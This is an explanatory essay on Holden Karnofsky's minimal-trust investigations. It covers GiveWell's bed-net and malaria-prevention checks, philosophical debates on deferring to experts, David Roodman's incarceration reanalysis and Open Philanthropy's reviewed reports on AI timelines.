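# Holden Karnofsky's minimal-trust investigations and independent checking at Open Philanthropy

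## What a minimal-trust investigation is

A minimal-trust investigation is an attempt to judge a claim without relying on other people's judgment. The investigator studies the case for and against the claim, ideally until they can keep up with experts on that narrow point. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), where he wrote that the practice had probably shaped how he thinks more than any other activity. At the time he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI.

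Karnofsky came to grantmaking through charity evaluation. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that can show evidence of helping people at low cost, as Karnofsky explains in *The Wicked Problem Experience*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had begun funding AI safety in 2015. Karnofsky had left before the name change, so the work he led there carries the old name.

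He now works for the AI developer Anthropic. Harvard's profile *Holden Karnofsky* lists a period in between as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, reported that he joined in January 2025 to work on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He also sat on the board of OpenAI, a rival developer, from 2017 to 2021. METR, which he once advised without pay, discloses in its profile *Holden Karnofsky* that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife. These ties are relevant to whether readers should trust what he says about AI.

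### Deference, and why he sometimes suspends it

Deference, or taking someone's word, means adopting a belief because another person holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some form, and he sees no real alternative. For example, he has never read a study on toothbrushing, but he brushes twice a day because most reasonable-seeming people think it worth doing. He also accepts that official climate forecasts are probably about as good as anyone can make them.

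Karnofsky does not count reading both sides of a debate as a minimal-trust investigation, and his climate example helps to explain why. He had read many arguments and counterarguments about climate change but still could not say much about how climatologists' models work or exactly what is wrong with the various sceptical points. His belief came mostly from noticing who was on each side and how they argued, so the reading had mainly helped him choose whom to defer to. Classes have much the same limit, since students usually take the teacher's word for the evidence behind the syllabus. Karnofsky says a minimal-trust investigation is "always enormously more work" than reading both sides or taking a class. He suspects that the vast majority of people have never done one, even in communities that pride themselves on critical thinking, and he thinks that schools and books almost never teach people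 how, though some jobs do.

Karnofsky says the exercise trains his intuitions about what and whom to trust, which brings his other beliefs closer to the ones he would hold if he could check everything himself. He says it also reminds him how much work it takes to understand an issue. Without that reminder, he writes, it is easy to feel that one understands it after learning a few talking points.

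### The bed-net investigation

Karnofsky finds the practice hard to describe except by example. The example he works through in detail, from GiveWell's early years, is the claim that long-lasting insecticide-treated nets are a cheap and effective way to prevent malaria. A moderately informed person would argue for it roughly as follows. The nets keep mosquitoes off people while they sleep, and the insecticide repels and kills the insects. Researchers gave nets to some people at random and not to others. A Cochrane review, a systematic summary of such trials, found that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Nets cost a few dollars each. The biggest worry is that people leave them unused or fish with them.

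*Essential interventions for child health* gives that headline number, the Cochrane estimate, as about 5.5 lives, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.39 to 7.67, so the true effect could plausibly be a good deal smaller or larger.

Karnofsky started by reading the whole Cochrane review and many of the studies behind it, some of them old and hard to find. He learned that the original researchers had made great efforts to get people to use the nets, in some cases visiting daily or weekly. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2015) quotes the trial reports describing these efforts. One team reminded mothers weekly how to use the net, replaced torn ones, and checked every four weeks in the rainy season that families had tucked the nets in. Another went door to door to see that the nets hung properly. Charities that hand out nets today do nothing like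 this, so the trials alone could not show that a modern distribution works.

The trials were also out of date. The last one finished in 2001, and all of them had tested an older kind of net that needed fresh insecticide from time to time, not long-lasting nets. Changes since then in the amount of malaria, the design of the nets, or the mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide might have changed the effect. The review's author told GiveWell that no committee in the world would now permit another trial.

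Karnofsky and his colleagues looked for current evidence on each of these points, but it was scattered and hard to interpret. Many figures on net use came from asking people, who may have told the interviewers what they seemed to want to hear. GiveWell tried to get the raw data and the details of how the surveyors had collected it. Staff read manufacturers' product descriptions to compare modern nets with those in the trials. They also visited distributions, where everyone was keenly aware of their presence, and noticed that people could probably hoard extra nets and that many older nets had holes. Of the charities they asked for evidence, the Against Malaria Foundation was the most responsive. It could share photographs of people receiving and hanging nets, but at that time it had no figures on malaria cases before and after a distribution or on whether families still used the nets months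 later.

The holes led Karnofsky to rethink how the nets work. He came to believe that the insecticide provides most of the protection, and did so in the original trials too, perhaps mainly by killing mosquitoes after they have bitten someone. He can't remember how he and his colleagues reached this conclusion. If he is right, insecticide resistance is a bigger problem than it seems and torn nets are a smaller one.

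Some people told GiveWell that this caution was unnecessary, because malaria falls wherever charities hand out nets. Staff put a lot of work into the data behind that claim and came away unconvinced. In at least one case, the "data" on malaria were estimates from a model that already assumed less malaria in places with more nets, so citing them as proof that nets work is circular. Karnofsky does not cite it, but *Lives saved from malaria prevention in Africa* (Korenromp, 2012) uses similar reasoning. It says that estimates of deaths prevented "confirm" the substantial impact of nets, yet the modellers had produced those estimates by extrapolating from the trials of the 1990s. Such a calculation can show how many lives nets would save if the old effect still held, but not whether it still holds.

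The case for nets largely held up. Karnofsky used cross-country surveys and the Against Malaria Foundation's own reporting to estimate that people use their nets as intended about 60–80% of the time. He judged this comparable to the rate in trials, where use was far from universal even with weekly reminders. He still worried that real use might be much lower than the data indicated, and he worried about insecticide resistance, for which the evidence was suggestive but incomplete. He was much less concerned about people fishing with their nets than about people never getting around to hanging them.

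Later work supported the worry about resistance but did not overturn the conclusion. GiveWell's *Insecticide Resistance and Malaria Control* (2018) gives a very rough guess that resistance made nets one-third less effective in the areas where the Against Malaria Foundation worked, and GiveWell has since put the loss at about one-quarter. It still rated nets as highly cost-effective under both estimates. Funding decisions also continue to rely on the conclusion. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* describes a $96 million grant, recommended in December 2024, for about 35 million nets in four African countries.

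Karnofsky warns that this outcome is not typical. He counts the bed-net case among the investigations that taught him least, and says that GiveWell's checks on other programmes are usually more complicated and leave far more doubt. He still learned which facts the conclusion depends on and which of them might change. The word "minimal" is apt because he was still relying on survey respondents, a charity's reports about itself and his own colleagues.

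In a 2023 reply to Karnofsky, Seth Ariel Green described doing a similar check on another malaria programme that GiveWell supports and coming away much less convinced. Green attributed the difference to his default distrust of research from before the replication crisis, when scientists found that many published results did not hold up in repeat studies. The two checks covered different programmes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that two people can both investigate deeply and still disagree because they trust old studies to different degrees.

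The other comment, on the forum version of *The Wicked Problem Experience*, questioned whether such a detailed investigation was necessary. The reader suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that a few quick heuristics would have led to the same net charity, and that another group, Giving What We Can, had found it much faster. The reply, evidently Karnofsky's, was that Giving What We Can had probably relied on GiveWell's recommendation. He granted that a quicker method often gets part of the way, but he thought the details matter more as the stakes rise, partly because more money depends on them and partly because people who want the money can learn to game a shortcut.

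### How much checking counts

The time an investigation takes varies widely. Karnofsky put the bed-net work at dozens of hours at least, maybe hundreds, spread over years. He has spent more than ten hours on a single important study, but only a handful on some personal medical questions where he already knew the area. What he calls checking attribution can take less than an hour. When one person criticises another for saying something, he finds the original passage and reads enough of it to decide whether the critic has been fair. He has found misrepresentation so often that he no longer believes claims of the form "person A said X" by default, even when they come with a quotation. He gave David Roodman, a researcher who also worked for Open Philanthropy, as an example of someone who investigates especially deeply, going as far as reproducing other people's calculations.

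The amount of work also depends on the subject. Analytic philosophy takes little work to investigate because the evidence is mostly arguments and thought experiments that a reader can weigh directly. For a result in theoretical economics, Karnofsky works through the mathematics with examples and reads other papers to find unflagged assumptions. In 2021 he listed AI among the fields he wished he had time for. He wanted to build a model himself, replicate a key experimental finding and see what happened when he changed the pieces. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he later counted the question of whether AI could make this the most important century in history among his minimal-trust investigations, so he evidently thought one could investigate that larger question without having done the experiment.

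The term "minimal-trust investigation" covers both an hour's reading and years of work, and within days of Karnofsky's post a reader objected that it could be misused. The reader, AllAmericanBreakfast, was commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The user feared that an annoying fraction of people would say "minimal-trust investigation" when they had only looked up an article's citations, and preferred "X-hour investigation", together with a list of the sources consulted and the reasons for choosing them. Karnofsky replied that he had not defined the term "tightly enough to make it a hard term to abuse", but he thought it could be useful anyway.

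One of the uses he had in mind came from another commenter, Michael Plant, who worried that effective altruists deferred too much to their leaders. Criticising a respected figure can look rude, or suggest that the critic has failed to understand. Plant thought a critic could avoid both problems by announcing a minimal-trust investigation, since the critic would be claiming only to want to work the matter out personally.

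Others soon used the term more loosely. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism and listed the minimal-trust investigation first among its suggested formats, separately from fact-checking and from red-teaming, which means setting out to find the strongest case against something. Its description included suspending trust and trying to understand both sides oneself, but left out the standard of keeping up with experts, which is what makes the work take so long.

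AllAmericanBreakfast's proposal seems the better guide for anyone reading such an investigation, though hours are a crude measure, since an experienced investigator may learn more in ten than a beginner in fifty. William Kiely, another commenter, wrote that he often checks attributions and thinks many others in the community do too, but that on anything larger he almost always stops after a handful of hours, partly because he has no training in evaluating studies. Karnofsky's remark that most people have never done a minimal-trust investigation is therefore plausible only for long investigations. Short ones can still meet his standard if the claim is small enough, since an hour may be plenty to establish what someone said, though far too little to establish whether nets save lives.

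### Learning by writing

In *Learning By Writing*, which he called "a sort of sequel", Karnofsky (2022) explained how someone can get from knowing nothing about a topic to the long kind of investigation. He organises his learning around writing, and reads only to help with what he is trying to write. He sets out eight steps and follows one question through them, whether human life has steadily got better over history.

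1. Pick a topic. He looks for claims that would be important if true and that might be true.
2. Read and discuss a little. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces that defend the claim, attack it or review the evidence. Here he read the relevant parts of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, then looked for critics of the two books. Most of what he found concerned how peaceful hunter-gatherers had been.
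3. Write down a hypothesis and defend it, long before being qualified to have one. His first version held that life had improved throughout history, that the best data covered the last few hundred years, and that violent hunter-gatherer societies fitted the same trend.
4. List the weaknesses. His charts all came from books that might be biased, he had only skimmed the critics, and violence is just one aspect of life.
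5. Pick a subquestion and read more. He skips around in books and papers, hunting for the passages most likely to change his overall claim.
6. Revise the claim or switch sides. He tried arguing the reverse: hunter-gatherers had got important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, and agriculture had ruined them. He now thinks that both versions were wrong.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times. His later drafts were more guarded. Hunter-gatherer gender relations seemed bad, on evidence far from conclusive. Violence had been high and had probably risen after the arrival of agriculture, before falling at some unknown point.
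8. Ask other people for feedback, beginning with acquaintances and moving on to experts and the public. They take over much of the work of finding weaknesses, and he goes back through the loop.

Unusually, Karnofsky writes a conclusion at step 3, before most of the reading. He does this because debates branch into many smaller questions. "Has life got better?" splits into a separate question for every measure of wellbeing and every period, and someone who tried to master both sides of each would never finish. Once he had written down his claim, he could see that close study of one more chart of recent progress would hardly affect it, whereas the hunter-gatherer period might overturn it. The danger is growing attached to a view formed in ignorance. He recognizes this, naming spotting the flaws and changing sides as the traditionally hard steps, and does not claim to be as good at staying open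 as he could be.

Karnofsky admits that the process is unpleasant. Half the time, he says, he ends up agreeing with the experts or with conventional wisdom. It can also take weeks, as it did in 2007, when he tried to write a page explaining what GiveWell's first recommendations meant. His first draft said that GiveWell had identified the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, which was not true. The next was so apologetic that he wondered why anyone would read it. He settled on saying that the top charities were the ones with verifiable, demonstrated impact, and decided to support this by checking the websites of 48 charities that had not taken part. He expected this to take about eight hours, but after more than two weeks he was a third of the way through the list, and after another week, 60%. He tells the story from memory and doubts that every detail is accurate. He thinks he could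 have avoided much of the work by rewording the claim, and he calls the research GiveWell published that year "actually pretty bad". When its recommendations began to move large sums of money a few years later, they no longer included any of the original top charities.

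## Using a few deep checks to decide whom to trust

Karnofsky cannot repeat the bed-net work for every belief he holds, so he uses a few such checks to decide whom to believe about everything else. His argument has three premises:

1. Nearly all of a person's beliefs have to rest on trust.
2. Someone who studies a small part of a subject deeply can tell which people reason well about that part.
3. Those people deserve more trust on the rest of the subject.

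Karnofsky says he has used this method in hiring and management as well as in choosing which scholars to believe. He judges claims in a similar way, since he came to expect certain faults after enough checks in social science and medicine. For example, people who eat vegetables do better in many ways, but he suspects they also do many other things people think they should do, so the vegetables may not be the cause. He also distrusts most medical claims that rest only on a biological mechanism, and most claims that something is "proven".

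Karnofsky's ideal person to trust on a topic has put huge amounts of time into it, does minimal-trust investigations of it, and takes an interest in almost every school of thought about it. On baseball, he would pick someone who studies advanced statistics and also watches a huge number of games. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a fourth criterion, incentives to be truthful, and pointed out that it can favour someone who has investigated a topic but doesn't work in it, since they may have nothing to sell.

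### Can a novice judge an expert?

The premise that trust is unavoidable has strong support in philosophy. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. Anyone who insisted on checking everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

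Hardwig accepted that people can choose where to be independent, which is all Karnofsky's practice requires. But he doubted that laymen can pick out the good experts. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm it. Asking other doctors helps, but then the patient is relying on them. Hardwig thought that even a patient who hears conflicting opinions should not read up on the problem and make their own diagnosis. He allowed a layman to discount an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

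Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials and ratings they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He thought that track records might be the best of these, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. For example, ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. On interests, he cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference supports adding honest incentives to Karnofsky's list.

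Levy (2024) replied in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that these tests fail in the disputes where people most need them. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In a debate, a well-prepared speaker with a bad case can seem more convincing than a real expert. Levy thinks people mostly use such tests to extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to its professors. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same tests and go further wrong.

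Karnofsky has a partial answer, because Goldman and Levy both discuss people who remain novices. Goldman contrasts them with scientists, who can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own knowledge of the subject. He calls this "direct calibration", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In a deep check, the investigator tries to learn enough to do the same on one narrow question, so it matters that the investigator can keep up with experts. Someone who stops after a few hours may have gained confidence without learning to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good.

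### From one part to the rest

Even a successful check covers only part of a subject. Karnofsky admits that he can easily misunderstand that part because he lacks an expert's wider knowledge, and that someone may understand the subject very well overall without having looked closely at the part he chose. He therefore looks for people who are thoughtful, open-minded and responsive when discussing that part, even if they disagree with him. This makes him less likely to reject a good source because of his own mistake. However, a likeable person who handles questions gracefully could pass the same test even if they were a poor source.

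A deeper problem is that expertise can be very narrow. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, gives the example of a historian of Renaissance Italy who knows a great deal about farming and markets but little about the intellectual life of the cities. A reader who found this historian excellent on grain prices would learn little about whether to believe them on philosophy. The reader might still learn that the historian reads sources carefully and admits doubt, and those habits seem more likely than knowledge to carry over. Deep checks are therefore better for identifying people who will say when they don't know than people who are right about everything in a field. A sensible precaution would be to check a second, unrelated part of the subject after deciding whom to trust.

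Forecasting raises the same difficulty. In a 2018 interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky granted that nobody can know what will happen in 20 years, but thought that a forecaster could be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Anyone can check a forecaster's calibration on predictions for the coming year. It is much harder to establish whether the skill extends to the decades-long forecasts that a funder of AI safety work needs.

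### When checking makes beliefs worse

Checking can also do harm. Levy argues that on questions where experts agree, laypeople who investigate for themselves are more likely to form false beliefs than those who defer. He does not think conspiracy theorists are lazy. People on a large conspiracy forum spend a lot of time assessing evidence, and some groups that opposed Covid-19 measures held tutorials on how to analyse raw infection figures. Many of these people would do well by Karnofsky's criteria of dedication and firsthand investigation. Requiring a real interest in opposing schools of thought might rule some of them out, but an outsider may find that interest hard to judge.

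Levy's remedy is to investigate a subject to understand it rather than to find out who is right. Pupils who test Hooke's law on a spring and get the wrong answer assume they made a mistake, but they can still learn from the exercise. He thinks laypeople should treat most of their disagreements with experts this way, although many failures of different kinds could eventually count against the experts.

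Karnofsky's bed-net investigation does not fit this advice, since GiveWell needed an answer to decide where to send money. But Levy's argument assumes an expert consensus to defer to. Experts agreed that nets had worked in trials, but the evidence on modern distributions was scattered across surveys and charity reports.

Karnofsky thinks such gaps are common. In 2018 he told Wiblin that it was hard to generalise about when to trust expert consensus, but that he often starts by asking whether the work would fit into academia. He thinks universities reward new discoveries and clever methods much more than redoing existing studies and working out what a funder or government should do about them. His example was David Roodman's Open Philanthropy review of research on prison and crime. Roodman tried to reproduce the most prestigious studies and found what Karnofsky called fatal flaws in about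 half of them. Roodman's best estimate was that modest cuts in US imprisonment would have no effect on crime, which readers would not have concluded from the studies' abstracts.

Many journals rejected the paper. Karnofsky attributed this to its lack of novelty, but he was defending work his own organisation had commissioned, and the journals may have had other reasons. The example also offers little encouragement to amateurs, since Karnofsky considered Roodman the gold standard among reviewers of evidence.

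### Two disputed checks

Seth Ariel Green, the reader who came away unconvinced by a malaria programme, had looked at seasonal malaria chemoprevention (SMC), in which charities give young children preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication*, evidently Green's essay, questions GiveWell's estimate that the programme saves a life for every $5,000 spent. It gives three reasons: the measured effect is small and imprecise, the trials included other treatments at the same time, and the research lacks the safeguards that became common after the replication crisis. GiveWell had relied on six of the seven randomised trials in a Cochrane review, plus a later trial.

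The essay's author later estimated a 50% chance that a perfectly conducted new trial would find no statistically clear effect on deaths. This is a weaker claim than saying the medicine saves nobody, because deaths are rare enough that a trial can miss a real effect.

Green's distrust of older studies came partly from an earlier deep check, his critical review of research on whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. The strongest studies did not show the benefits that many experts considered proven. He then applied that lesson to malaria research. Karnofsky also recommends learning from past checks, although he talks about learning what tends to hold up within a particular field. Whether a lesson from prejudice research applies to drug trials is debatable, since a drug's effect probably varies less with the setting. Two careful people can come to trust different things because they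 happened to check different fields first.

The essay did not persuade GiveWell to drop the programme. In *Podcast Episode 23* (2026), GiveWell still describes the programme as one of the most cost-effective it has found and says it has recommended more than $500 million in grants to it. GiveWell is confident that the drugs are effective in West Africa but has substantial doubts about eastern and southern Africa.

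The other case concerns the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement. In *William MacAskill misrepresents much of the evidence*, Alexey Guzey checked the sources behind one of MacAskill's books. MacAskill replied that most of the alleged major errors were not errors. He said that GiveWell, whose research Guzey had accused him of misusing, had read the manuscript before publication and was happy with how he had presented its work. Guzey later revised the essay, admitted that several points were wrong and apologised for the first versions, but stood by his central claim.

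One commenter on the forum called Guzey's essay an example of a minimal-trust investigation, and another called it one done badly. The critic thought Guzey's conclusions were far more severe than the errors justified and that he had not changed his mind enough when people answered him. The defender replied that Guzey had started out neutral about MacAskill while other readers had started with a high opinion of him, so Guzey could reasonably end up with a lower opinion than they did, and a lower one still after the Centre for Effective Altruism broke a promise to keep his draft confidential.

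The critic seems right that finding errors is not enough, because a checker also has to decide how much each one matters. The defender's point about starting positions shows why two people may weigh the same error differently. But the complaint that Guzey had apparently not changed his mind at all is too strong, given the corrections and the apology.

### Agreement among people who defer

Guzey's essay is not a fair test of Michael Plant's proposal that effective altruists do minimal-trust investigations of each other's analyses, because its title accuses MacAskill of misrepresentation, while Plant imagined a critic who begins by expressing respect. But a polite label would not remove the fear of criticising people with more power, which Plant also raised.

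Goldman's work suggests a further reason to take up the proposal, even if the checks find no mistakes. He asked how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first's. The measure is how much likelier the experts are to believe a claim if it is true than if it is false. For two experts, X and Y, this ratio is the product of two parts:

[P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

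Suppose X believes the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 4, which moves a listener from even odds to 80% confidence. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the view independently, the ratio rises to 16 and confidence to about 94%. But if Y repeats X's opinion nine times out of ten, whether or not the claim is true, Y's part of the formula equals 1 and the listener should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers agree.

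Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that it is often a mistake to count how many people hold a view, but argues that opinions can add evidence even when they depend on someone else's. For example, a group's agreement with its leader may count for something if the group chose the leader carefully, because that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

Goldman's own standard does not require complete independence. Y's agreement counts as further evidence if Y has listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X never considered, and found that the reasons hold up. This is close to what Plant wanted effective altruists to do. If most of them believe something because a few leaders do, a check that ends in agreement is useful too, because it adds evidence for the belief instead of just repeating it.

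### Trusting AI companies

Karnofsky applied a different method to AI companies in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked whether people who felt let down by OpenAI should worry that Anthropic would disappoint them too. Karnofsky said that he tends to "trust very few people about almost anything". He warned against trusting a company because of one promise, governance mechanism or safety policy, since circumstances change and the company may later decide that the promise was a mistake. He suggested looking at everything a company has done and comparing it with its competitors, giving its decisions more weight than its statements. People who cannot do that could choose to trust no AI company and, in his view, still do useful safety work.

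This is a broad survey rather than a deep check of one part, which makes sense because a company under commercial pressure may behave well on one matter and badly on the next. Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic strikes a better balance than others, and said he could list 20 things it had done that showed serious responsibility. He thought outsiders could reach a judgment from public information, although he also counted knowing the founders extremely well as an advantage. His financial stake in Anthropic makes him a poor person to defer to about the company under the test of honest incentives, but readers can use his method without accepting his conclusion.

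## How Open Philanthropy checked its own views on AI

Open Philanthropy did not set out to check its bets as thoroughly as GiveWell checks charities. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky, who wrote the essay, compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he had no basic preference for the safe one. He also suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does.

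Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for such successes cannot demand strong evidence, because ideas that already have it usually have other backers too. Open Philanthropy would not defer to expert opinion either. He would worry if no experts agreed with him, but where experts disagreed with each other, he wanted staff to learn enough to pick a side. He also accepted some risk of an intellectual bubble. Many of the staff, himself included, had friends in the effective altruism movement, and he did not want to lose the advice of the people whose opinions he valued most. As safeguards, staff would disclose their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and try to understand the most important issues themselves.

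Karnofsky and Cari Tuna approved grants but still relied heavily on trust in their staff. They questioned staff mainly about the arguments that seemed most important or doubtful, and planned to ask less as trust grew. This approach had the same weakness as Karnofsky's personal method of choosing whom to believe, since a staff member could answer every question well and still be wrong about something nobody asked about.

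Open Philanthropy also expected its staff to say what they had not checked. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there, asked authors to say which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The support might be a careful reading of a study, a quick skim or only an intuition. He gave "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" as an example of a useful phrase that rarely appears in scientific papers. He considered GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, with its 125 endnotes, an extreme that most analysts should not try to match. Authors who follow this advice can still be wrong, but they make their mistakes easier for readers to find.

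### Re-running the research on prisons

David Roodman's study of incarceration went much deeper than these norms required. Open Philanthropy was funding campaigns to reduce the US prison population, and Roodman's task was to find out whether their success might increase crime. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) reviewed about three dozen studies, all of which used either randomised experiments or accidents of the justice system that work almost as well, such as the chance assignment of defendants to strict or lenient judges. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data and computer code for eight studies and re-ran them. He found significant problems with the methods of seven and came to a very different interpretation of four.

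Roodman concluded that longer sentences hardly deter anyone. Prison prevents crime outside its walls while people are inside, but those people tend to commit more crime after release. Five studies measured both effects in the same place, and in four of them the later increase was at least as large as the earlier reduction.

This conclusion suited a funder that was already paying for campaigns against imprisonment, and at least four of Roodman's reanalyses weakened evidence that prison reduces crime. He addressed this risk of bias openly in his summary, *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), where he also made the best case he could for the opposite view, leaving out his own criticisms of those four studies. On that view, each year of imprisonment avoided leads to extra crime that costs between $22,000 and $92,000. The benefits are about $92,000, mostly from taxpayers' savings and the value of freedom,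 so avoiding imprisonment would about break even in the worst case.

Roodman published his data and code, and an author from each of the four studies commented on a full or partial draft. These reviewers had good reason to look for his mistakes. In his blog post *The Roodman Replication* (2017), one of them, Alex Tabarrok, passed on Roodman's warning against taking such research at face value.

However, Roodman started the check late, at about the time that Open Philanthropy hired someone to run the programme. He defended this timing by saying that people always have to act on incomplete information, and can keep gathering more while they do.

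### From conversations to reports

The AI programme also began before the detailed checking. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

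Karnofsky had looked at surveys of AI researchers, but he gave them little weight because most respondents seemed to have answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. The advisers and three other researchers listed the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's combined opinions pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

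Karnofsky said plainly that outsiders could not check this reasoning. He had not published the list, and nobody had documented most of the conversations. The only ways he could think of for a reader to reach his view of those problems were to become a technical expert or to build up the same kind of trust with people who were. Muehlhauser later used the passage as an example of good transparency. The disclosure was honest, but it showed that an important part of the case for a major programme depended on deference to a few friends.

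By 2018 or early 2019, more money depended on the answer. Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy had to decide which areas would grow most. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* that the team wanted to work out when transformative AI might arrive instead of relying on deference and Karnofsky's earlier conversations. She had expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but complications kept coming up, and the project grew into *Bio Anchors*, a long report that forecasts transformative AI from the computation needed to train it.

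The work lowered her estimate of the probability by 2036 from perhaps 20% or 25% to between 12% and 15%. She said that several colleagues had also held higher estimates. Her new estimate was still consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%". Even though her estimate had fallen, she was more frightened than before, because the prospect now seemed real to her.

In another interview with the same podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said it had felt "very unhealthy" to bet so much on informal conversations, whiteboards and scattered documents that a sceptic could not examine. Open Philanthropy therefore started what it called worldview investigations, writing up its most important assumptions at length so that others could criticise them. This was an exception to its usual practice, since it had given up the goal of explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders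 could critique every decision, according to its post *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*.

### Who wrote the reports and who reviewed them

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote the main reports. Besides *Bio Anchors*, these were Joe Carlsmith's *Brain Computation*, Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors* and *Explosive Growth*, Roodman's *Human Trajectory* and Muehlhauser's *Past AI Forecasts* (the short titles are from Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, 2021). Open Philanthropy then commissioned the outside reviews.

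| Report | Question | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| *Bio Anchors* | How much computation would it take to train an AI to do the hardest things humans do, and when will someone be able to afford it? | Machine-learning researchers |
| *Brain Computation* | How much computing power would match a human brain? | Neuroscientists; notes of more than 20 expert conversations are public, but no written reviews |
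| *Semi-informative Priors* | What should one expect, knowing only how long people have tried to build such AI, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded? | Academics who study probability and uncertainty |
| *Explosive Growth* | How likely is the world economy to grow by more than 30% a year by 2100? | Economists |
| *Human Trajectory* | Where does the long-run trend in economic growth lead? | None, though *Explosive Growth* covers much of the same analysis |
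| *Past AI Forecasts* | Were earlier predictions so over-optimistic that people should discount today's? | None |

The two reports without outside reviews came from the person who wrote Open Philanthropy's most thorough check and the person who wrote its guide to transparency. *Past AI Forecasts* dates from 2016, before the worldview investigations began, but its lack of outside review still matters because Karnofsky used it to answer one of the most common reasons for doubt, that people have been wrongly predicting powerful AI for decades.

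Outside reviews can improve a report. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek called Davidson's draft on economic growth inspiring but raised several concerns, and Davidson noted that he had since made substantial changes, often because of this feedback. Published reviews also let readers see what the experts disliked. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. Muehlhauser's guide is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

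Approval from these reviewers is weaker evidence than their objections, because Open Philanthropy chose them. An expert who thinks the whole subject is silly will probably decline the work, and one who hopes for a grant has a reason to be polite. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Simon and Vasco, 2022) lists the reviewers of *Bio Anchors*, who included Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto; Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind; and Marius Hobbhahn, who had received funding for independent research on AI safety. People like these can find technical mistakes, but most of them already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and by Goldman's measure, approval is weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have given it anyway.

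Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but said that no disagreement seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature. That standard is easy to meet because, as he also said, these questions have no field of experts.

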